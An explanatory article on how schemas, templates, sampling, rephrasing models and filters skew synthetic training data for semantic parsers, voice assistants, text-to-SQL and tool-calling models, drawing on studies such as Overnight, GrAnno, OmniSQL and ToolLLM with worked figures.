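# Bias from schemas, templates and rephrasing models in synthetic training data

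## How template-based training data are made

Template-based training data are example requests written by a program rather than collected from people. Developers use them to train voice assistants, systems that answer questions from a database, and agents that operate other software. Each example pairs a sentence a user might say with the formal instruction the system should produce from it. The program starts with a schema, a formal list of what users can ask for: the domains (calendar, music and so on), the operations in each domain, and each operation's arguments and their allowed values. It picks operations from the schema and puts them into words using templates, which are sentence patterns with blanks, such as "Play {song} in the {room}". A language model then rewords the sentences to make them sound less mechanical.

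Xu, Semnani and colleagues (2020) showed in *AutoQA* that this method works. They trained a question-answering system only on machine-made examples, and it translated 62.9% of people's natural questions into exactly the right database query, averaged over six domains. The same kind of system reached 69.3% when people supplied the annotations and rewordings. But every sentence in such a dataset depends on somebody's decisions about what to list, how to phrase it and what to throw away. Those decisions can fill a dataset with some subjects and ways of talking and leave out others, and a model trained on it may inherit the gaps.

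### Why developers generate requests

Developers often need training data before a product has any users. *Genie* (2019), a generator of language parsers for virtual assistants, addresses this problem. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues, 2026) adds two related situations, in which users' needs keep changing or a product moves to a new region. For example, a travel platform from the United States that launches a trip planner in India has no trip-planning data from the Indian market.

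Money and time also matter. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation* (Soudani, Petcu and colleagues, 2026) describes crowdsourcing, the usual way to collect conversations, as costly, slow and hard to adapt to new domains. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) cites a comparison in which people took about 1,000 minutes and $221 to $300 to label 3,000 film-review sentences, while the language model GPT-3 produced 3,000 labelled sentences in 46 minutes for $14.37. However, a classifier trained on 6,000 of GPT-3's sentences reached only 76% accuracy, against 88% for one trained on the 3,000 that people had labelled.

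Privacy law is another motive for using synthetic data. A practitioner interviewed for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) said that the company must delete real customers' feedback after 30 days and answer data-protection requests about it, but has no such duties for a synthetic version. Interviewees called the legal position a gray area, however.

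One advantage of templates is that the labels are correct by construction. To label a real question for a database system, an expert has to read it and write the matching query in a formal language. A template-based generator produces the sentence and the query together from the same template, so nobody has to interpret the sentence. This guarantee no longer holds once the sentence is reworded, even by a person. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 17% of the rewordings that people wrote changed the meaning.

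### One request from schema to training example

Soudani and colleagues divide generating conversations into three stages: preparing the input, writing the utterances and filtering the result. A hypothetical home assistant can illustrate what happens in these stages and who makes the decisions.

The product team writes the **schema**, usually from a list of what the software can already do. One entry is play_music(song, room), and the allowed rooms are the kitchen, the bedroom and the living room. The schema does not cover requests for a podcast or for music in the garage. Later steps cannot correct this omission because they all draw on the schema.

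FunctionGemma is a language model small enough to run on a phone. Google's training data for it cover seven phone workflows, including calendar events, maps and the flashlight, but omit phone calls, text messages and screen brightness. In *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026) tested the model on fifteen functions that include the missing ones. The version tuned on Google's data got 17.2% of the requests exactly right, compared with 29.3% for the version without that tuning. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee suspect that the tuned model confidently issues calls it has learned, such as opening the Wi-Fi settings, when a different call is needed. The omissions probably don't explain the whole drop, because accuracy also fell, from 31.5% to 6.8%, on turning on the flashlight, which both sets of functions include under different names.

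A sampling program then picks a **request structure**, which specifies the operations, their arguments and how they are combined. Suppose it picks play_music with both arguments filled, though it could have picked the song alone or music combined with a calendar entry. The engineer who writes the sampler decides how complex the combinations get and how often each appears. Because the possible combinations multiply quickly, the toolkit in *Schema2QA* (2020), on which Xu and colleagues built, samples a limited fraction of them, up to a depth the developer sets. Kulkarni, Tseng and colleagues (2024) set the mix by hand in *SynthDST* when they generated dialogues about hotels, trains and restaurants. Half of their conversations introduce new details, 10% change a detail the user gave earlier, and 5% repeat or delete one. They describe the mix as realistic, but a developer without users has no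 real conversations to check such figures against.

A developer supplies **templates** for the wording, such as "Play {song} in the {room}". The number varies widely between systems. Kulkarni and colleagues wrote two to four templates for each of 22 conversational moves, while the Schema2QA toolkit has 800 that serve every domain. With these, one fact about a person can appear as "people who are alumni of Stanford", "people with a Stanford degree" or "Stanford people". Even a set this large misses the ways people compress ideas. Xu and colleagues give the example of "books with at least 1 award", which a reader would more naturally call "award-winning books".

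**Slot values** fill the blanks in a template. They may come from a database, as in *Demonstrating CAT* (2022), where the system completes a developer's template "I want to watch {movie_title}" with titles it has on file. They may also come from a language model, in which case famous values tend to dominate. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* that an unguided generator will probably fill a stock-ticker argument with popular symbols such as AAPL (Apple), so nobody learns how well the function-calling model handles obscure ones. In the home assistant example, the program inserts "Yellow Submarine" and "kitchen" to produce the seed sentence "Play Yellow Submarine in the kitchen". Researchers in semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into formal queries, call this a canonical utterance.

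A **rephrasing model** now rewords the seed sentence. Crowdworkers did this for *Genie* and *Schema2QA*, while Xu and colleagues used a neural network and Kulkarni and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. With a model, the wording depends on whoever writes the prompt and, less visibly, on whoever trained the model. Kulkarni and colleagues prompted theirs for text that was "more fluent, engaging, polite, and coherent". A rewording that follows this prompt will not be as terse as "yellow submarine, kitchen". They had also tried giving the model a whole exchange to reword at once, but it invented slot values and moved details from one speaker to the other. Rewording each utterance separately fixed these errors and kept the text close to its template, but made it somewhat less varied. They found the style still too uniform and added a second round of rewording, with instructions drawn at random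 from a short list.

In the home assistant, the model returns "Could you put on Yellow Submarine in the kitchen, please?" A **filter** then checks whether the meaning has changed. Xu and colleagues use a parser trained only on template sentences, and keep a rewording if the parser produces the original query from it. Without this filter, average accuracy on their development questions dropped from 67.4% to 49.3%. But they acknowledge that it may discard correct rewordings too. The most likely losses are sentences far from any template, which rewording was supposed to contribute. Retraining the parser on the rewordings that were kept and filtering again can recover some of them.

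Abbasiantaeb and colleagues used a second language model to label the intent of each user turn and dropped turns where that label differed from the intended one. This filter removed about 7% of the turns in one dataset and 9% in another. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee checked only that the function exists and that its required arguments are present and of the right type, so a fluent sentence attached to the wrong function would pass.

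The final **training example** pairs the reworded sentence with the call play_music(song="Yellow Submarine", room="kitchen"). Its format is also a choice. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee used a language model to write their own dataset directly from the schema, and each example maps one user message to one sequence of calls. They list what the dataset leaves out, including clarifications and corrections over several turns, speech-recognition errors and incomplete requests.

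### What people ask and how they ask it

A dataset can go wrong in the requests it contains or in the wording of those requests. Herzig and Berant (2019), in *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing*, who measured the two effects separately for a well-known way of building question parsers, the Overnight method, write the distinction as a product:

p(x, z) = p(z) · p(x | z)

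Here p(z) is the share of all requests that have structure z, and p(x | z) is the share of those requests worded as x. If 2% of requests ask for a song in a particular room, and 10% of those follow the pattern "Play {song} in the {room}", then 0.2% of all requests have both that structure and that wording. Either factor can differ between real use and the synthetic dataset.

The schema and the templates mostly determine p(z). If every filled template becomes one seed sentence, an operation with twenty templates gets twice the weight of an operation with ten. This effect is easy to overlook because developers are thinking about wording when they write templates. Templates and rephrasing together determine p(x | z). The filter can shift both distributions, because it may reject some operations and some phrasings more often than others.

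Generation bias is a systematic difference between synthetic data and real use, caused by a step in the generating process. Unlike random variation, the same kind of difference would appear if the generator were run again. Coverage is the share of what real users do that appears in the dataset at all, or often enough for a model to learn it. Diversity is how much the items in a dataset differ from one another, whether or not they resemble anything a user would say. For example, ten thousand distinct questions about obscure chess openings would be diverse but would cover almost none of what people ask a home assistant to do.

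Interaction style is how a user makes a request, such as whether they use a fragment or a full sentence, are polite or curt, ask all at once or over several turns, and make corrections. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues described such styles in their prompts, including formal questions, short keyword queries, commands that start with a verb, slang with the occasional emoji, and aggressive demands. Two users who want the same action can differ in all of these ways, so interaction style belongs to p(x | z).

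### A worked example with three domains

In this invented example, an assistant has 12 calendar operations, 6 media operations and 2 health operations, such as logging a dose of medicine. Each operation has 10 templates, and the generator fills each template 20 times. This produces 12 × 10 × 20 = 2,400 seed sentences for calendar, 1,200 for media and 400 for health. A language model then replaces each seed sentence with five rewordings, and a filter keeps 95% of the calendar rewordings, 90% of the media ones and 60% of the health ones.

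| | Calendar | Media | Health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed sentences | 2,400 (60%) | 1,200 (30%) | 400 (10%) | 4,000 |
| After rephrasing | 12,000 (60%) | 6,000 (30%) | 2,000 (10%) | 20,000 |
| After the filter | 11,400 (63.3%) | 5,400 (30%) | 1,200 (6.7%) | 18,000 |
| Real use | 40% | 20% | 40% | |

Health makes up a tenth of the seed sentences because it has 2 of the schema's 20 operations, not because anyone chose that share. Users have no reason to spread their requests evenly over operations, and in this example they make as many requests for the two health operations as for the twelve calendar operations.

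Rephrasing multiplies the dataset by five but does not change the shares. If n(z) seed sentences have structure z, and every seed sentence is replaced by k rewordings with the same meaning, the new share of z is k·n(z) divided by k times the total number of seed sentences, and k cancels. The filter changes the shares. If it keeps a fraction a(z) of the sentences with structure z, their new share is a(z)·p(z) divided by the average fraction kept. For health, this is 0.6 × 0.10 / 0.9, or 6.7%, a sixth of its share in real use.

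Xu and colleagues started with 270,081 template sentences in each of six domains, but automatic rewording and filtering produced 212,274 sentences about books and 340,721 about music. Having fewer reworded sentences does not necessarily explain low accuracy. Books had the lowest test accuracy of the six domains, at 54.1%, but music had the second lowest, at 57.3%, despite having more reworded sentences than books.

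A developer who knew the real shares could correct the mix by rewording health sentences more often. To match the 11,400 calendar examples, each of the 400 health seeds would need about 47 rewordings, because the filter keeps only 60% of them. The new sentences would still come from the same 20 health templates, so the extra rewording would correct p(z) but do little to correct p(x | z).

Suppose that some users correct themselves in a second turn, saying "Play Yellow Submarine in the kitchen" and then "no, the bedroom". Every template in the example produces one sentence, and the rephrasing model turns that sentence into another with the same meaning. The dataset therefore contains no corrections, whether it has 4,000 examples, 20,000 or two million. Corrections appear only if somebody provides for them. Kulkarni and colleagues did so by including a conversational move for updating an earlier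 detail, so their dataset contains corrections in the proportion they chose.

### When a skewed mix becomes unfair service

Health requests make up a smaller share of the dataset than of actual use, which is a statistical skew. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) distinguish statistical bias, a systematic mismatch between a training sample and the world, from societal bias, the objectionable social conditions that even accurate data can record. They also note that in popular media, a "biased" model has come to mean one that performs unjustifiably worse for disadvantaged groups.

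A skew in the training data can lead to social bias in the usual sense, meaning worse service for some groups. If older people send most of the health requests, and the model handles these poorly because it saw few of them in training, older people get worse service. Average accuracy may hide this. Suppose the model gets 90% of calendar and media requests right and 60% of health requests. It would score 88% on test sentences from the same generator, where health requests are rare, and 78% in real use, where they are more common.

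Skewed data do not always make a model unfair, however. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed some or all members of disadvantaged groups from classifiers' training data, then tested the classifiers on intact data. Across five tabular and two medical-image datasets, underrepresentation led to discrimination less often than the literature usually claims. Labels biased against a group did more harm, especially when other features in the data revealed who belonged to it. The classifiers predicted things such as income and skin disease, so the finding applies only loosely to assistants. An assistant may well handle a group's rare requests if they resemble common ones, but it has less to learn from when the requests need operations or phrasings that appear nowhere in the training data.

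A model can also serve some groups unfairly when its training data are not skewed. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) points out that if a group makes up 5% of the population, even a sample that represents the population perfectly will tend to produce a model that is less robust for that group. Matching real use is therefore a sensible target for a dataset, but it does not guarantee equal service.

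### What practitioners report

Between May and August 2024, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build generative AI and 10 specialists in responsible AI, from 14 organizations in the United States. Some practitioners limited what the generating model could write. Most often they had it write variations of examples that people had selected, while others gave it structured templates that set the output's format and steer it toward particular topics or demographic groups. Practitioners were attracted by the control, and one said that with synthetic data "you have full control of what you're generating".

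Practitioners could not always control what the model generated. One wanted prompts that reflected a range of social identities, for safety tests, and found that "all the responses were about tacos", because a single example that mentioned Mexican food had leaked into the pipeline and overridden other instructions. Another asked only for synonyms of a fixed list of prompts and still could not tell how the model had changed their meaning. For "red" it supplied colours but also "bloody", and it might have produced political or racist terms without anyone noticing. Both practitioners were generating data to test models, but the same techniques produce training data, where such errors would feed into the model itself.

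Few interviewees had a systematic way to catch such faults. Most commonly, they scrolled through examples, which they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". Scrolling can reveal obvious repetition, such as tacos appearing in too many examples. It is much less likely to reveal that health requests make up 7% of a dataset when they should make up 40%, because each request looks fine by itself and the missing ones are not visible. Practitioners wanted diverse data but struggled to define diversity, and often settled for counting examples that did not repeat. One described calling the generator a thousand times and checking how many results were redundant. The 18,000 examples of the three-domain assistant could score very well by that measure. Another practitioner, who worked on safety evaluations, had no user data to judge the spread of the outputs, and a third said that people did not want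 to do validation "because of the urgency associated with everything".

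## The Overnight method for training question parsers

Herzig and Berant took their measurements on Overnight, a method that Wang, Berant and Liang introduced in *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight* (2015). It produces training data for a parser that turns questions into database queries, in a domain where nobody has asked any questions yet. The name comes from a demonstration that Wang and colleagues began 24 hours before their paper was due. They spent less than half an hour naming the contents of a recipe database, had crowd workers reword sentences overnight, and trained a parser in the morning. The parser answered 70.8% of the test questions correctly, but those questions came from the same process as the training data.

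### From a query to a question

The person building the parser writes a short list that gives each property in the database an English name, so that publicationDate becomes "publication date". A grammar that serves every domain then combines these names. One of its rules takes a kind of thing and a property and produces a phrase of the form "[thing] that has the largest [property]", together with the query that finds it. For a database of publications, this leads to the following example:

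- Query: argmax(type.article, publicationDate)
- Seed sentence: "article that has the largest publication date"
- A worker's rewording: "what is the newest published article?"

The output of one rule can fill a blank in another, so the grammar has no longest sentence. A program therefore lists every query up to a chosen depth, which is roughly the number of nested rules. Ten workers reworded each seed sentence, taking 28 seconds each on average. After removing duplicates, Wang and colleagues had 12,602 examples in seven domains.

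"Building a Semantic Parser Overnight" presents this exhaustive listing as an advantage over collecting questions from people. WebQuestions, a well-known collection of real questions, has none whose answer is a number, so a parser trained on it would never learn to give one. Overnight's grammar, by contrast, uses every rule at least once. But this completeness covers what the database can answer, and people may ask for only a small part of that, or for something else.

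Wang and colleagues also assumed that shallow examples would be enough. People compress clumsy phrases, turning "parent of alice whose gender is female" into "mother of alice", but the pieces they compress are small. A parser that has seen these pieces should be able to combine them in longer questions. In a test on calendar questions, a parser trained on sentences with at most one embedded noun phrase correctly parsed 28.1% of sentences with two. Its accuracy on those sentences was 47.5% when the training data also included sentences with two.

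The parser did worse on questions written outside this process. It scored 56.4% on a standard set of questions about United States geography, while the best parsers of the time reached about 90%. Wang and colleagues also asked crowd workers to make up calendar questions without seeing any seed sentences. The grammar could express only 52% of the 181 usable questions. Another 20% referred to time relative to the present, as in "What time is my next meeting?", and 14% needed a property or name that the system lacked, such as a meeting's agenda. The parser got 46.3% of the 95 expressible questions right, compared with 74.4% of held-out rewordings about calendars.

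### The mix of queries

To find out where such losses come from, Herzig and Berant rebuilt the procedure for two existing datasets of questions with known queries, GeoQuery (United States geography) and Scholar (academic publications). They kept only the questions that Overnight's grammar could express at some depth, which was 99.3% of GeoQuery and 96.7% of Scholar. Their results therefore provide little evidence about questions the grammar cannot express, which made up almost half of the calendar questions.

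The generated queries, listed to depth 5, had a very different mix from the real ones:

| Share of examples containing | GeoQuery, real | GeoQuery, generated | Scholar, real | Scholar, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation ("state with no rivers") | 1% | 55% | 1% | 57% |
| Two conditions ("2019 parsing papers") | 19% | 80% | 42% | 78% |
| A maximum ("the longest river") | 27% | 14% | 18% | 8% |
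| Counting ("number of papers") | 10% | 2% | 16% | 2% |

Half of all questions contain a negation. This was not a deliberate choice, and probably results from listing every combination. In the grammar, a condition such as "that borders california" usually has a counterpart with "not" in it. If every condition had exactly one such counterpart, half of the queries with one condition and three quarters of those with two would contain a negation. Queries with two conditions also outnumber those with one, because there are more ways to choose two.

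Herzig and Berant then checked which real questions had a counterpart among the generated ones. They compared query patterns, in which a type such as "state" replaces each specific name, so that questions about rivers in Texas and rivers in Ohio count as the same. Coverage depended heavily on depth:

| Depth | GeoQuery examples generated | Real GeoQuery covered | Scholar examples generated | Real Scholar covered |
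|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 166 | 51.7% | 91 | 17.4% |
| 5 | 4,480 | 76.5% | 2,283 | 63.7% |
| 6 | 249,617 | 89.4% | 91,739 | 90.9% |
| 7 | 2,086,830 | 94.1% | 655,516 | 95.2% |

Each extra level combines the phrases from the levels below in new ways, so the number of examples grows rapidly while fewer real questions are left to cover. Going from depth 5 to depth 6 in GeoQuery multiplies the examples by 56 and adds 13 percentage points of coverage. Herzig and Berant stopped at depth 5 and paid workers 6 cents per rewording. At that price, rewording every GeoQuery sentence once would cost about $270 at depth 5, $15,000 at depth 6 and $125,000 at depth 7.

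Missing patterns greatly reduced accuracy. A parser trained on the GeoQuery rewordings correctly answered 78.7% of the real questions whose patterns it had seen in training, but only 10.7% of the others. For Scholar, the figures were 65.6% and 5.2%. Uncovered questions tend to be more complex, which may explain part of the gap but not all of it. The same kind of parser trained on real questions scored 86.3% on GeoQuery's test set. If about 76.5% of the test questions have covered patterns, as in the rest of the data, that parser must have answered at least 42% of the uncovered ones correctly, even if it got every covered one right.

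The generator also produced unrealistic queries. Herzig and Berant read 100 random examples from the GeoQuery set and judged 31 unlikely to occur in real use. In Scholar, the grammar can generate a query for the "total publication year" of the papers on a subject, which adds up the years. The query is valid because years are numbers. Workers struggle to reword such sentences, so these examples may introduce errors into the data as well as take up space.

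Like the Schema2QA toolkit, *Genie* samples voice-assistant commands instead of listing them all. It samples fewer commands at each greater depth, so most are simple and a minority show how the parts combine. It also trains the parser on the seed sentences, along with rewordings of a small fraction of them. Crowd workers wrote the test commands after looking through a list of the assistant's functions and putting it away. The parser got 46% of these commands right when trained on rewordings alone, 53% when trained on seed sentences alone and 62% when trained on both. The clumsy seed sentences apparently helped because they covered many more combinations of functions than people could feasibly reword. An earlier dataset for the same assistant, built much as Overnight prescribes, had led to 95% accuracy on rewordings and about 40% on realistic commands.

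### Wording with the queries held fixed

Overnight data differs from real data in both its queries and its wording, so a direct comparison can't separate the two effects. To separate them, Herzig and Berant started from real examples. They kept each query, discarded the human question, and used the grammar to generate a seed sentence for the query. Twelve graduate students in natural language processing then reworded the seed sentences, with instructions to make them significantly different from the originals, and Herzig and Berant corrected the typos.

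This gave them two training sets with the same queries in the same proportions, so p(z) was identical and only the wording, p(x | z), differed. They trained the same kind of parser on each set and tested both on the same real questions, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the wording or from chance variation in training. Researchers can also audit a dataset by swapping one step like this.

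| Training data | GeoQuery | Scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions with their correct queries | 86.3% | 83.4% |
| Students' rewordings, real mix of queries | 77.7% | 73.5% |
| Overnight: crowd workers' rewordings, generated mix | 61.9% | 40.8% |

The change of wording alone lowered scores by 8.6 points on GeoQuery and 9.9 on Scholar, even though the students were skilled and had tried to avoid the phrasing they were shown. People who read "river that traverses california and that has the largest length" tend to write something like "What river that traverses California has the largest length?", whereas a user who has never seen that sentence asks, "What is the longest river in California?" Crowd workers who are less practised or don't know the subject would probably stay even closer to the seed sentence.

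The bottom row suggests that the wrong mix of queries did more harm than the wording. Moving from the real mix to the generated one lowered scores by another 15.8 points on GeoQuery and 32.7 on Scholar. This step also replaced students with paid crowd workers, which may explain some of the loss. All these parsers scored above 80% on held-out examples from their own training source, so a developer who tested only on generated data would have noticed neither problem.

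Herzig and Berant's parsers used ELMo, an early pretrained language model that represents each word based on the sentence around it. When they replaced ELMo with an older method that gives a word the same representation in every sentence, the accuracy lost because of the wording grew to 13.3 points on GeoQuery and 11.0 on Scholar. Better language models might therefore shrink this gap, but it is less obvious that they would help with queries that are missing from the data.

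### Matching real questions to generated sentences

To remedy this, Herzig and Berant proposed GrAnno, which uses the grammar to label real questions instead of inventing new ones. It starts with questions whose queries are unknown. A program compares each question with the generated seed sentences and shows a worker the five most similar. The worker picks the one with the same meaning, or none. Each seed sentence comes with its query, so picking one labels the real question with that query.

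In the first round, similarity depends only on how close the words of the two sentences are in meaning. The workers' choices then become training data for a better similarity model, which searches again for matches to the questions still unlabelled. After a few rounds, workers had labelled 89% of the questions. Because nobody has to reword the generated sentences, the grammar can run to depth 6, where it covers about 90% of real questions. The resulting dataset has users' wording and users' mix of queries, except for the questions that no worker could match.

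Parsers trained on this data averaged 70.6% over the two datasets, against 51.3% for Overnight and 84.9% for real questions with their correct queries. Labelling both datasets cost $155, compared with $515 for Overnight's rewordings. Some of the gap with real questions came from workers choosing the wrong sentence, as accuracy rose to 75.8% in a simulation where they made no mistakes. The other nine points must come mostly from questions that were never labelled, which are likely to be the most complex ones or those worded least like the grammar's sentences.

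GrAnno needs real questions, which Herzig and Berant suggest taking from query logs or from people trying out a prototype. Wang and colleagues designed Overnight for developers who have neither. GrAnno also cannot label a question that the grammar cannot express, such as the one about a meeting's agenda, though a large number of unmatched questions would at least reveal the omission.

### Generating better seed sentences

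Yin, Wieting and colleagues (2021), in *On The Ingredients of an Effective Zero-shot Semantic Parser*, tried to narrow both gaps using only generated data. Like Xu and colleagues, they used a neural network to reword the generated questions and a parser to filter the results.

To choose the mix of queries, Yin and colleagues ran the grammar to depth 6 and kept a small selection of the results. They scored each seed sentence by its probability under GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, and used the score as a stand-in for how likely a user is to ask the question. They then grouped the sentences by query pattern and kept the 2,000 best-scoring groups at each depth. Keeping half as many groups left about 3,000 of 1.7 million sentences for Scholar and still covered 88% of the real queries. Choosing examples at random instead of by score lowered accuracy by about 8 points on Scholar and 7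 on GeoQuery.

For the wording, they added grammar rules that directly produce compressed phrases, such as "most recent" in place of "that has the largest publication date". The rules for superlatives alone raised accuracy on Scholar from 67.3% to 77.8%. They also trained the rephrasing model on examples chosen for variety. With the more conservative model that Xu and colleagues used, accuracy on Scholar would have been 69.9%.

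Averaged over five training runs, the test results were as follows:

| Method | What people supply | Scholar | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight | Rewordings | 41.0% | 55.8% |
| GrAnno | Real questions, matched by workers | 68.3% | 69.4% |
| Yin and colleagues | Grammar rules | 75.5% | 74.1% |
| Full supervision | Real questions with correct queries | 79.7% | 81.9% |

Generated data thus did better than real questions with imperfect labels. The method needs no labelled questions, but it still depends on knowing how users talk. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that writing good rules for compressed phrases takes a user study or a sample of real data. Scholar is also an easier test than a log of spontaneous questions would be, because part of it consists of crowd workers' rewordings.

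When they kept 8,000 groups per depth instead of 2,000, coverage of real queries rose slightly in both datasets, but accuracy fell from 77.8% to 75.5% on Scholar and from 72.8% to 67.9% on GeoQuery. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the drop may be partly due to chance. Another plausible reason is that the share of Scholar training examples with a query pattern that real users need fell from 7.5% to 2.9%. Many of the rest were questions that users are unlikely to ask, such as how many titles the least-cited papers have. The rephrasing model got about 70% of likely sentences right but only about 30% of unlikely ones, so the added examples also introduced errors.

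Selecting examples by probability also skewed the data. GPT-2 assigned higher probability to smooth phrases like "City in US", and more than 30% of the selected GeoQuery examples linked a place directly to its country in this way, compared with only about 8% of real questions. Yin and colleagues suspect that these examples took the place of others that would have been useful.

The parser still had difficulty with uncovered questions, whose patterns were missing from the training data. With 2,000 groups per depth, it answered 50% of them in Scholar and 38% in GeoQuery, compared with 82% of the covered questions in each. Herzig and Berant had found only 5% and 11% on uncovered questions. Yin and colleagues think that having many more patterns in their training data, about 1,900 for Scholar, helped the parser learn how parts combine.

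### What stronger language models have changed

Most recent work of this kind concerns SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Language models now often write the queries as well as the questions. Researchers usually compare the resulting data with Spider and BIRD, two datasets in which people wrote both the questions and the queries.

Overnight's grammar produced too many negations. Newer generators that let a language model choose the queries still produce a mismatched mix, which leans towards complexity. *OmniSQL* (2025) describes a set of 2.5 million generated examples. In early trials, smaller models wrote queries that were too simple and larger ones wrote queries that were too complex, so the developers made each prompt specify one of four difficulty levels, picked at random. The finished queries average 1.75 joins (a join combines data from two tables), compared with 0.94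 in BIRD and 0.48 in Spider. *EvolSQL* (2026) used a language model to develop BIRD's queries further and reports 130% more joins than in BIRD.

It is hard to say whether this takes them further from real use, because Spider and BIRD are not records of what users ask. *Beyond SELECT* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) sorts the examples in both by type of request, using categories drawn from business use. Spider contains only queries that read data, not ones that add, change or delete it, and both collections cover the other categories unevenly. OmniSQL's 2.5 million examples also only read data, because its developers discarded every other query.

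Leaving some kinds of query out of the training data still harms the parser. In *COAL-SQL*, Cai, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 3,000 random examples from BIRD, and again on 3,000 examples without aggregation (operations such as counting and averaging). The model did worse when trained without aggregation, most of all on questions that needed it. They then looked for query structures unlike any in a set of 3,000 BIRD examples and had a model write one new example for each. In their full system, choosing structures this way gave 64.9% accuracy on BIRD, against 64.4% when they chose at random. The gain was larger on databases outside BIRD, with 85.3% against 83.4% on Spider and 53.9% against 49.8% on a set of 299 science questions. Filling gaps deliberately seems to help, but the half-point gain on BIRD is only about eight questions.

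The evidence on wording is more encouraging. *RingSQL* (Sterbentz, Cushing and colleagues, 2026) returned to templates, using 32 hand-made query templates and generators, with GPT-4o-mini to reword the questions. Four small language models trained on 5,000 of these examples averaged 69.8% accuracy across six benchmarks, compared with 68.5% after training on the same number of human-written examples from either Spider or BIRD. By contrast, real questions were always the better training data in Herzig and Berant's experiments.

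This does not show that the wording gap has closed. The models already scored 67.2% before this training, so they depended much less on the new data than the parsers of 2019 did. GPT-4o-mini was also given three similar questions from Spider each time it reworded a sentence, which gave it human phrasing to imitate. Human-written data kept some advantage on benchmarks from the same source. RingSQL's examples also differ from the human ones in both queries and wording, so the effects of the two cannot be separated as they can in Herzig and Berant's results.

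Developers still try to keep questions from copying the wording of their source. *Finding the Right Tables and Columns* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to write a realistic question about a database without using any table or column names, sometimes in figurative language. OmniSQL's generator specifies one of nine styles for the question, including concise, colloquial and vague.

Vagueness is hard to imitate in data that pair every question with one correct query. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2025) cites studies of real-world systems in which a large share of users' questions were ambiguous. OmniSQL's example of a vague question asks for the names and addresses of "those older students", but it comes with the kind of note real users rarely attach, explaining that "older" means 18 or over.

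## Which tools and values appear in tool-calling datasets

Tool calling lets a language model operate other software. The model receives a user's request and descriptions of the available tools, then returns the name of a tool and its arguments, as in the home assistant's play_music call. Unlike a question parser, which usually serves one database, a tool-calling model may have to use tools that were not in its training data, so developers train it on thousands of tools, whose descriptions together act as the schema.

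### Where the tools come from

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) downloaded descriptions of 53,190 real tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers offer access to their services. They removed tools that failed, responded slowly or returned poor results, which left 16,464. A program drew small groups of these tools, usually from related services, and ChatGPT wrote requests for each group.

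The prompt requires ten requests at a time, each of which must need two to five tools, state the required values and run to at least thirty words. It also calls for a mix of commands, questions and statements, some polite and some straightforward. The tone can therefore vary, but the rules exclude short requests for one thing and requests that leave out a detail. In one example request in the prompt, a user who wants to name a kitten after the basketball player Kobe Bryant asks for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel for the party. A real user seems unlikely to ask for this combination, which appears to have been chosen to involve three unrelated tools.

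ChatGPT then looked for a series of calls that would fulfil each request, using live responses from the services. Qin and colleagues kept only the successful attempts, which left 126,486 examples from nearly 200,000 requests. This filter probably removed difficult requests more often than easy ones.

In *APIGen*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) started from the ToolLLM pool. They dropped tools that returned errors and, to keep the data challenging, tools that take no arguments. They kept 3,539 tools and added 134 Python functions. Some everyday requests, such as asking for today's headlines, need no arguments. Language models wrote requests together with the matching calls. A program checked the format and ran each call, and another model judged whether the result answered the request. Between 34% and 84% of the examples passed, depending on the model that wrote them. Passing examples went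 back into the pool of samples for later prompts, so patterns that pass easily may spread.

*ToolACE* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to generate both the 26,507 tools and the conversations, which several models produced together. The range of tools therefore depends on what a language model generates rather than on which services are publicly available.

Later datasets inherit these choices. *ToolGate* (2026) still describes the ToolLLM data as widely adopted. In *ToolMind Technical Report*, Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) gathered about 20,000 tools from existing public datasets, including APIGen and ToolACE. More than a quarter of their finished examples are reworked APIGen examples. So a kind of tool that a filter removed in 2023 can still be missing two datasets later unless somebody adds it back.

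### Mostly tools that look things up

In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the tools in ToolLLM, ToolACE and the tool-calling part of Nemotron, an Nvidia training dataset whose tools also came from language models. They sorted them into three types. Read tools retrieve information, such as a weather forecast. Write tools change something, for example by deleting a file or creating a record. Process tools compute a new result, such as a resized image.

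Read tools made up more than 75% of the tools in these datasets, and more than 90% in some. Shi and colleagues also rated each tool's difficulty from 1 to 5, based on how complex its arguments are, how much specialist knowledge it requires and how much damage a mistake could do. More than 80% of the tools scored 1 or 2.

The tasks were also simple. In more than 90% of the samples, the longest dependency chain had a length of only 0 to 2. A dependency chain is a series of calls in which each call depends on the one before, such as looking up a customer's number, using it to find an order and then canceling that order.

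Shi and colleagues explain the shortage of write and process tools in two ways. Among real services, these tools often require an account, a login or a complicated installation, so dataset builders end up with read tools that anyone can use. When a language model invents the tools without further guidance, it proposes the most common kinds, which retrieve information. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from an experiment.

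Chains of tool calls can be short even when the available tools would allow longer ones. The tools offered in an average ToolLLM example have 2.48 dependencies among them, such as one tool's output serving as another's input, but the calls use only 0.31. The procedure for choosing and combining tools rarely produces longer tasks. In the terms used earlier, the schema contains these request structures, but p(z) gives them little weight.

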